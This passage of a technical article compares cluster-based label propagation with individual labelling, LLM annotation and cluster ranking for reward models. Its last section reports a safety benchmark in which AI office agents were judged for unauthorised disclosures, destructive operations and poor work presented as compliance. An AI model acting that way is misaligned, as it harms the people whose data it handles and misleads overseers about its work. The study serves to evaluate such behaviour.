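or, solved for the ratio of the two times,

c / t < (N − u − a) / K

Without outliers or an audit, the right-hand side is the average number of items per cluster. Labelling by cluster then saves time as long as judging a cluster takes less time than judging all its members separately.

For the chatbot company, with 100 clusters and an audit of 400 replies, the limit is (10,000 − 400)/100 = 96. If an annotator needs 20 seconds to read and judge a reply, labelling all 10,000 by hand takes about 56 hours. The company then needs no separate audit, because it can set aside some of the labelled replies as test data.

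| What annotators do in each cluster | Time per cluster | Total, including the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one representative | 20 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Judge five representatives | 100 seconds | 5.0 hours |
| Look over the whole cluster | 3 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| Read all 100 replies | 33 minutes | 57.8 hours |

Cluster labelling passes this test easily, but the test is too lenient. It compares 10,000 labels of which at least 4% are wrong with 10,000 individually judged labels. If the company only wants a good classifier, it doesn't need to label all 10,000 replies by hand. It needs M of them, where M is the number of individually labelled replies that would train an equally accurate classifier. Both approaches need test data, so the audit drops out of the comparison. Cluster labelling then saves time only if

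M > K × c / t + u

With five representatives per cluster, c / t is 5 and the company has no outliers, so M must be greater than 500 for this to save time. With a three-minute look at each cluster, c / t is 9 and M must be greater than 900. If 500 individually labelled replies would train an equally good classifier, judging five representatives per cluster takes as long as labelling those replies, and looking over whole clusters takes longer.

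The company cannot calculate M in advance, but it can find out whether M is above 500 without any extra judgements. If it draws the five representatives at random from each cluster, it already has 500 individually labelled replies from across the data. It can train one classifier on those 500 and another on all 10,000 labels, then compare them on the 400 audited replies. Propagation has helped only if the second classifier is better. However, about 36 of the 400 replies are unacceptable, so the comparison will detect only large differences in how many of them each classifier catches.

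### Labelling fewer items one by one

The simplest alternative is to label a random sample and train on it. A sample of 500 replies contains about 45 unacceptable ones, all correctly labelled apart from annotators' mistakes. About 20 of them are of the kind that label propagation gets wrong in mixed clusters. Propagation produces 500 correct examples of unacceptable replies, but also the 400 errors.

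The propagated labels will probably improve the classifier more if the lost replies resemble the other unacceptable ones. If the lost replies are a separate kind, such as those with a wrong dose, the random sample's 20 correct examples will help more.

Random samples have also become more competitive, because good embeddings let a simple classifier learn from few labels. In *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning*, Nguyen, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 embeddings for several image collections. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, the classifier reached 89.8% accuracy with labels for about 2,000 randomly chosen images, or 4% of the training set.

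The researchers compared random samples with ten active learning methods, including their own, CCMA. The table shows the accuracy of five approaches after the same number of labels. Food101 contains photographs of 101 dishes.

| Which images annotators label | CIFAR-100, about 400 labels | CIFAR-100, about 2,000 labels | Food101, about 400 labels | Food101, about 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
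| Random | 78.7% | 89.8% | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Lowest confidence | 74.4% | 89.9% | 63.0% | 86.4% |
| Smallest margin between the two likeliest categories | 82.6% | 91.2% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| Typical images from crowded regions (ProbCover) | 77.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| CCMA | 83.4% | 91.6% | 78.1% | 90.8% |

With 400 labels, choosing the images with the lowest confidence did 4 points worse than random choice on CIFAR-100 and 14 points worse on Food101, probably because a classifier with so little training gives unreliable confidence estimates. Choosing by the margin between the two most likely categories was more reliable, and with 2,000 labels it beat random choice on both collections. This is consistent with Dasgupta and Hsu's experiment with handwritten digits, in which margin-based sampling overtook their cluster search after about 2,000 judgements.

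Typical images were most useful when there were few labels. ProbCover led on Food101 with 400 labels, but with 2,000 it was only half a point ahead of random choice on Food101 and almost two points behind it on CIFAR-100. Once the classifier can recognise typical members of each category, more typical examples improve it little.

CCMA had the highest accuracy with 2,000 labels, but it beat random choice by only 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on Food101. It looks for images on which the classifier disagrees with a second model that links pictures to words, and spreads its choices over different parts of the data. A project should check what a random sample of the same size achieves before building anything complicated. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test propagated labels, so their table doesn't show whether propagation would have beaten CCMA.

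Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, tested labelling typical items without propagating the labels. At each step, the algorithm adds the item that most reduces the average distance from all items to their nearest labelled item. With 148 labels on a small collection of handwritten digits, the classifier's error rate was about 3 percentage points lower than with randomly chosen items. The method gave little or no benefit on artificial data whose two classes overlapped heavily.

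Equilbey's mathematics explains why pure clusters help even without propagation. Treat each labelled item as the representative of the items closest to it. A classifier's average loss on all items, E, then differs from its average loss on the representatives, R, by a limited amount:

|E − R| ≤ λ × d + L × τ

R weights each representative in proportion to the size of its cluster. λ measures how fast the loss can change with distance, and L is the largest possible loss. d is the sum of the distances between items and representatives with the same label, divided by the number of all items. τ is the share of items whose label differs from their representative's, which equals the share of wrong labels that propagation would produce.

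If τ and d are small, a classifier that does well on the representatives must also do well on everything else. Pure clusters therefore make propagation both safer and less necessary. The inequality was rarely useful as a numerical guarantee, because its right-hand side usually exceeded the largest possible loss. Still, in nearly all the comparisons, τ tracked the error rate on the image collections better than the distances did.

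### Having a language model label everything

A language model can label every text individually, so texts in a cluster don't need to share a label. Price used to be an argument against this. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, point out that most projects send one text and one question per request, so they pay for the same instructions each time. Labelling 100,000 texts on four questions this way takes 400,000 requests, but putting 25 texts and all four questions in each request reduces that to 4,000.

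In one study, eight models were tested on 3,962 tweets about content moderation that trained research assistants had labelled. With 100 tweets per request instead of one, six of the models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, and the cost fell by more than 80%. With 250 or more, two small reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points, partly because their output was often unusable. Asking up to ten questions at once made little difference for seven of the eight models.

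The experiment produced 963,151 labels for about $152, or roughly 0.016 cents each. At that price, labelling the company's 10,000 replies, which takes a person 56 hours, would cost less than $2. The replies are longer than tweets, and the company might want a more expensive model, but even at a hundred times the price, the labels would cost about $160.

Batching saves money without skipping any texts, so it adds no propagation errors. This weakens the case for having a language model label only the representatives. In Hou and colleagues' test on film reviews, for example, propagation lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Few projects with short texts would now need to accept that loss to save money, but projects with very long documents, videos or billions of items might.

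The model's mistakes are a bigger problem than its price. They can be systematic, for example if the model consistently misapplies the company's rules for medical advice. People therefore need to correct some of its labels, and they have to choose which ones.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a method for choosing them. Their data consisted of pairs of responses, each with a label for the better response. Developers use such data to train reward models, which score responses according to people's preferences. The method works as follows:

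1. A language model, GPT-4o, chooses the better response in every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these choices and then scores all the responses.
3. For each pair, the program subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. A large positive difference suggests that GPT-4o was right, and a clearly negative one that it was wrong.
4. The program reverses the most strongly negative pairs automatically. People judge the next ones on the list, where the reward model disagrees less clearly.
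5. The next reward model learns from the human judgements, each counted several times, and from GPT-4o's most reliable choices. Doubtful pairs are left out.
6. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole collection.

On HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 pairs about helpful and harmless responses, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% when people judged 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people judged 7%. On HH-RLHF, each human judgement raised accuracy about 16 times as much as correcting a random pair, and on TL;DR about 5 times as much.

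Xu and colleagues then trained chatbots on the different sets of labels. Another language model, acting as judge, compared each chatbot's responses with those of the model it was trained from. The table shows how often this judge preferred the newly trained chatbot.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs corrected | 52.5% | 59.8% |
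| GPT-4o, with selected pairs corrected | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected corrections did better than human labels for every pair, but this was easier to achieve in the experiment than it would be in practice. The human labels came from existing datasets, which contain many mistakes. The researchers trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, 25% on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR. They then used the altered labels both as the truth and as their simulated annotators' answers. Such labels will be easier for another reward model to predict than real people's judgements. The result supports choosing corrections carefully rather than at random, but 6 to 7% is probably too low an estimate of the human work required.

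A company could use the same idea for classification by training a classifier on a language model's labels and having people judge the items on which the two disagree. The classifier would also learn the language model's consistent errors, so a random audit would still be necessary.

Correcting a model's labels can also take longer than the number of corrections suggests, because the selected cases tend to be difficult and people have to look at each one properly. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous videos, annotators averaged 146 seconds per video when they started from a model's suggestions and 190 seconds without them, a saving of 23% over 180 sessions (interval 12% to 33%). Almost all the time saved by the language model must therefore come from items nobody checks.

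### Where propagation still pays

Propagation is most useful when only a few experts can supply the labels and language models or less specialised annotators can't replace them. Plankton research is an example, because cameras in the sea record images far faster than taxonomists can sort them. Annotating 1.2 million objects in 280 classes with *MorphoCluster* took 71 hours, or about 16,000 objects an hour. Even at one second per image, judging them individually would have taken more than 330 hours.

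The program shows the expert a cluster to approve or reject. If the expert approves it, the program lists similar images, most similar first, on pages of 50. The expert checks one page, skips ahead in larger and larger steps until the images no longer match, and then narrows down where the matches end. The program adds all the images before that point to the cluster, although the expert never sees most of them.

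In 90% of the classes, at least 88.9% of the sampled images belonged there. That is good enough for many purposes, but the remaining classes had higher error rates. The embedding model had also been trained on 392,000 plankton images already labelled by experts. A project without such a collection would probably get poorer clusters and save less time.

These researchers also wanted to discover classes that nobody had listed. A classifier trained on a labelled sample assigns every image to a known class, so images of an unfamiliar animal get mixed in with those of familiar ones. Researchers had searched 1.8 million images, mostly by hand, to find 450 of the marine worm *Poeobius*. Clustering can group images of an unlisted class before anyone has named it, provided that they are numerous and distinctive enough.

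Clusters can save expert time even when they don't reduce the total amount of work. In an experiment with *LOST*, 200 photographs were annotated in two stages. Drawing boxes around the objects without naming them took 64 minutes and required no special knowledge. An algorithm then clustered the boxes, and the clustered boxes were named. In one setting, the two stages together took as long as drawing and naming each box in one go. But an expert who only named the boxes would need between a third and a sixth of the time, which is worthwhile if the expert's time is much more expensive than that of the person drawing them.

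Propagation also has an advantage when making a label takes much longer than checking one. The clearest case is drawing object outlines. Checking clusters of machine-drawn outlines led to a better detection model than spending the same hours drawing them by hand. The chatbot company wouldn't get this advantage, because choosing between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" takes no longer than checking someone else's choice.

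Clusters of images are easier to judge than clusters of text. An annotator can see at a glance that one photograph in 50 shows a different animal, but has to read 50 replies to find the one that gives a wrong dose. Perez and colleagues expected this difficulty with text and audio, and suggested showing annotators a smaller selection from each cluster. That shortens the work, but makes annotators less likely to notice the exception.

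## Ranking clusters to train a reward model

The classifier in the earlier examples only labels replies as acceptable or not. To improve the chatbot itself, the company also needs to know which of two acceptable replies is better. People score inconsistently on a numerical scale, so annotators usually compare two replies at a time. The company trains a reward model on their answers, then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Annotators can save work here too by ranking whole clusters from worst to best.

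### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in detail. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

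The training loss is −ln(p), as for a classifier, but p is now the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the person prefers A and 1.31 when the person prefers B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss. Because the model computes its scores from the content of each output, it can also score outputs that nobody has compared.

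### CLRVis step by step

Ranking clusters for this purpose goes back to Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*. Their method, CLRVis, trains simulated robots. Annotators judge states, meaning the robot's position and movement at one moment, which they see as a picture. The method repeats five steps:

1. Sample. The robot acts under its current control program, called its policy, and the software collects 2,000 of the states it passes through.
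2. Map. The software embeds the states and arranges them on a t-SNE map. The embedding has two parts, one similar for pictures that look alike and one similar for states that the current reward model treats alike.
3. Mark and rank. A person moves the mouse over the points to see the pictures, draws a loop around each group of states that seem about equally good, and types in the order of the groups.
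4. Convert. Every state in a higher-ranked cluster counts as better than every state in a lower-ranked one.
5. Retrain. The reward model learns from these comparisons, the policy trains on the new scores, and the cycle starts again.

Here the person forms the clusters, using the map as a guide, and can ignore regions where good and bad states are mixed. But the person doesn't have to look at every state inside a loop, so many of the comparisons involve states that nobody has seen.

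Zhang and colleagues also tried two other kinds of feedback. People found it difficult to give an average reward for each cluster, and comparing two clusters at a time worked less well than ranking several. The robots sometimes got stuck in poor behaviour, probably because the states on the map were too similar. To give the person more variety to rank, the researchers let each run switch to random movements at a random moment.

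### 4,000 comparisons from one ranking

Suppose a person ranks five clusters of 20 states each. Five clusters form 10 pairs, and each pair gives 20 × 20 = 400 comparisons of states, so one ranking produces 4,000 comparisons. The 100 states form 4,950 pairs in total, and the ranking leaves out the 950 pairs within the same cluster. In general, M clusters of S states give M(M − 1)/2 × S² comparisons.

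These comparisons contain far less information than 4,000 separate decisions. There are 120 ways to order five clusters, so seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify the person's ranking. Drawing the clusters adds some information, but errors still come in groups, because each state appears in 80 comparisons and swapping two clusters that are adjacent in the ranking makes 400 comparisons wrong.

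A milder form of this problem appeared when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Annotators ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gave up to 36 comparisons per ranking. Each response appeared in at most eight of them, a tenth as many as each state in the example. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. The researchers solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

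Some comparisons are also wrong even if the person ranks the clusters correctly, because their rewards overlap. Assume that the true rewards in each cluster follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the means of two clusters are a distance d apart. The difference between a random state from the better cluster and one from the worse then has mean d and standard deviation σ√2. The comparison is wrong when this difference is negative, so

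share of wrong comparisons = Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means one unit apart, about 8% of the comparisons are wrong if σ is 0.5, and about 24% if σ is 1. Clusters further apart in the ranking overlap less. If the five means are evenly spaced, one unit apart, the errors are as follows:

| Distance between means | Comparisons | Wrong if σ = 0.5 | Wrong if σ = 1 |
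|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 8% | 24% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 3 | 800 | almost none | 2% |
| 4 | 400 | almost none | 0.2% |
| All | 4,000 | 3% | 12% |

A careful annotator can't prevent these errors. Suppose σ = 1 and the means of neighbouring clusters are one unit apart. The averages of two clusters of 20 states would be in the wrong order less than once in a thousand times, so the ranking is almost certainly right, but about a quarter of the comparisons between individual states in neighbouring clusters would still be wrong.

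The errors also affect the size of the score differences. If a person judged pairs from two overlapping clusters one by one, the state from the worse cluster would win about 24% of the time, and the reward model would learn a small score difference. After a cluster ranking, the better cluster wins all 400 comparisons, so the model can keep lowering its loss by moving the two clusters' scores further apart. Later rankings that divide similar states differently can correct some of this exaggeration.

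### Tests on three simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues gave three standard simulated robots new tasks. Reacher, a jointed arm, had to move as close as possible to a fixed point. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to stand on its head, and Swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe. To measure how well the robots did, the researchers wrote a true reward function for each task, which they hid from the reward model.

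Most of the annotators were simulated too. A program clustered the points on the map, discarded clusters that were small or too varied, chose clusters spread evenly from low to high reward, and ranked them by their true average reward. The researchers based the assumed time per ranking on how long real people took over a few rounds. For the baseline, another program compared individual states without error, and the researchers assumed each comparison took 3 seconds.

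When annotation time was short, the robots trained on cluster rankings did much better on Reacher and HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, both methods quickly came close to the best possible behaviour. The researchers then gave the baseline much more time and measured how long each method took to reach the baseline's best result:

| Task | Individual comparisons | Cluster rankings | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
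| Reacher | 3,345 s | 1,330 s | 2.5 times |
| HalfCheetah | 12,489 s | 1,800 s | 6.9 times |

Zhang and colleagues had expected individual comparisons to match or beat rankings if time was unlimited, because the comparisons contained fewer errors. They remained slightly worse. Each ranking covered the whole range from bad states to good ones, which may have mattered more than getting every comparison right.

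The speed-ups depend on the assumption that each comparison takes 3 seconds, the low end of the range in an earlier study where people compared short video clips. People may judge still pictures faster. At 3 seconds each, the baseline made 1,115 comparisons on Reacher and 4,163 on HalfCheetah. Cluster ranking would lose its advantage if a person could compare two pictures in 1.2 seconds on Reacher, which is very fast, or in 0.4 seconds on HalfCheetah, which is hardly possible.

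The simulated annotator is a bigger weakness, because it knew the true rewards when it chose its clusters. When a real person ranked clusters, the results were similar on Reacher and better on Swimmer, though with only three training runs each. Nobody tested a real person on HalfCheetah, where the speed-up was largest. The experiments also compared cluster rankings only with isolated pairs. Ranking a handful of individual states, as InstructGPT's annotators ranked responses, would also have produced several comparisons per decision, without labelling any state the person hadn't seen.

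### Comparing groups with real users

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further and tested it on people. Users compared two groups of short videos at a time, so the method also works when the reward depends on a movement rather than a single position. An algorithm arranged the videos in a tree of clusters, and users could pick a cluster at any level and remove videos that didn't fit. In ten test cases, clusters from the tree varied less in true reward than clusters formed on a t-SNE map.

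The researchers first tried Zhang and colleagues' conversion, which ranks every member of one group above every member of the other, but the robots often got stuck in poor behaviour. They therefore drew only as many pairs as the larger group had members, using each video at least once. Two groups of 20 then give 20 comparisons instead of 400. Across every pair of clusters in the five-cluster example, this method would give 200 instead of 4,000.

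Their simulations also show that a comparison from groups can be less useful than an individual one. With about 400 decisions per method, groups chosen by an algorithm yielded 1,209 comparisons on average, and the robots did somewhat better than with individual pairs, although the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers gave each method the same number of comparisons, the algorithm's groups did significantly worse than individual pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user who explored the whole tree did best in both tests. But this user picked groups by their true rewards, so a real person would probably choose less well.

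Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning then taught a one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes with each method. They produced 86.7% more comparisons with groups than with individual pairs, though one decision about two groups counted as several comparisons, so they did not necessarily make more decisions. The error rate was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs. The robots' average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with only ten people this difference could be due to chance. Users found comparing groups more efficient but harder, and one called choosing between two videos "less cognitively demanding".

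Choosing better pairs can also save comparisons, even without propagation. In simulations with 100 items, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, chose pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula needed more than 17,500 to do better. A cluster ranking produces many comparisons with predictable outcomes, because once the person has put neighbouring clusters in order, that order already implies that a state from the top cluster beats one from the bottom.

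### How far this carries over to language models

The robot tasks suit cluster ranking unusually well because positions that look alike tend to deserve similar rewards. A cheetah that is almost upright, for example, deserves almost the same reward as one that is fully upright. But two text replies that differ only in the dose of a medicine can deserve opposite ratings.

Suppose the chatbot company collects 100 replies to one medical question, and an annotator ranks five clusters of 20. The second-best cluster contains four replies with a dangerous dose, which should rank below all the others. The conversion labels each of them as better than all 60 replies in the three lower clusters. These 240 wrong comparisons are 6% of the 4,000 total, but three quarters of those that involve a dangerous reply. A cluster ranking also produces no comparisons within a cluster, so it omits the most useful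 ones, between the four dangerous replies and the 16 similar replies with a safe dose.

Such mistakes can do more damage in a reward model than in a classifier. A faulty classifier can miss rare dangerous replies, as the audit example showed, but a chatbot trained on a faulty reward model learns to write whatever scores highly, so it may give dangerous doses more often. InstructGPT's developers limited this kind of over-optimisation by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but such a penalty doesn't correct the scores.

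Annotators give some similar outputs different ratings only because they are inconsistent, and averaging ratings within clusters could help to reduce this inconsistency. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that annotators disagreed considerably about generated text, especially when two outputs were similar. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people who rated a computer player in real time gave very different ratings to nearly identical stretches of play. A second annotator's judgement of the same pairs would help to show whether a difference is real, as it would for the minority replies in a mixed cluster.

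Reading five sampled replies from each of five clusters also takes more than eight minutes, at 20 seconds per reply. An annotator who has read those 25 replies could rank them individually instead. Ordering them would take extra effort, but it would give 300 comparisons between replies that the annotator has read.

Developers normally train a reward model on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its scores may not be comparable across prompts, such as a request for a recipe and a question about tax. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had to adjust for this in *PerSPL* before they could use a reward model's scores to label new responses from different prompts. Ranking clusters that mix prompts would produce comparisons with little meaning, so the company would need many responses to each prompt. Cluster ranking is most promising where those responses fall into a few clearly different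 kinds, such as refusals, short answers and full explanations, and where the kind largely determines the quality.

Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their interface would scale to language models, and they recommend fewer than 200 behaviours per round even for robots.

### Other ways to spread preferences

Little work from 2025 or 2026 copies preferences between similar language-model responses in a cluster, and no published experiment seems to compare this with individual judgements. RLTHF, for example, sends selected pairs to people but doesn't copy their answers to similar pairs.

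The closest evidence comes from *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026), which compared a language model's activations on responses that people had preferred or rejected. The two groups had clearly different averages but mostly overlapped. Clusters formed from these activations would therefore probably contain many responses of both kinds.

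They trained a simple linear classifier on 500 human comparisons, instead of using clusters, and used it to choose the better response in up to 50,000 other pairs. On HH-RLHF, the collection of helpful and harmless responses, its choices matched the existing labels 57 to 62% of the time. This is low, but human annotators agree with each other on only about 63% of these pairs.

With a language model as judge, four of the five models tested made better chatbots when trained on the propagated preferences than when trained only on the 500 human ones. Human labels gave better results than the propagated ones once there were somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of them. The approximation for random errors, n(1 − 2ρ)², gives a similar range. At error rates ρ of 38 to 43%, 50,000 labels are worth about 1,000 to 2,900 correct ones. The agreement may be partly luck, since the classifier's errors are unlikely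 to be random and the existing labels also contain mistakes. But it suggests that a very large number of propagated preferences can be worth no more than a few days of human labelling.

Other researchers cluster the annotators. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) treats this as a compromise between one reward model for everybody and one for each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also groups people with similar preferences and trains one reward model per group, which helps when each person has made only a few comparisons. Clustering annotators lets one person's judgement count for others with similar tastes, but it doesn't extend a judgement about one output to similar outputs.

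### Clusters that choose what experts review

A project can also use clusters to choose what people review without copying their judgements to other items. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this in a safety test for AI agents, programs that carry out office tasks with tools such as email and databases. They ran six language models on 210 tasks under 16 conditions, such as a supportive or abusive supervisor. Three automated judges checked the recorded episodes for unauthorised disclosures, destructive operations and poor work presented as compliance.

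Each judge relied on examples labelled by experts. To choose the examples, the researchers embedded the recorded episodes, clustered them separately for each type of misconduct, and took the episode nearest the centre of each cluster. Three experts independently read each chosen episode in full, decided whether it was safe and wrote down their evidence, then settled disagreements by discussion. This produced 241 examples for disclosures, 238 for destructive operations and 477 for poor work.

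These labels applied only to the examples themselves. A judge assessing a new episode received the three most similar examples and the experts' reasons, but it still had to examine the new episode's own record, because two almost identical records could end up in the same cluster and need different labels. For example, an agent that drafts an email containing confidential data counts as safe, but one that sends it counts as unsafe.

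The 956 examples supported roughly 43,600 verdicts. Three other experts then labelled 200 episodes for each type of misconduct, half safe and half unsafe. None of these episodes were among the judges' examples. The judges agreed with the experts on 98.0% of the disclosure episodes, 97.5% of the destructive-operation episodes and 95.0% of the poor-work episodes. Luo and colleagues didn't report how the judges would have done with randomly chosen examples, so the benefit of clustering itself is unknown. This approach also requires a model to read every episode, but it avoids automatically copying an expert's verdict to an episode that differs in one decisive action.
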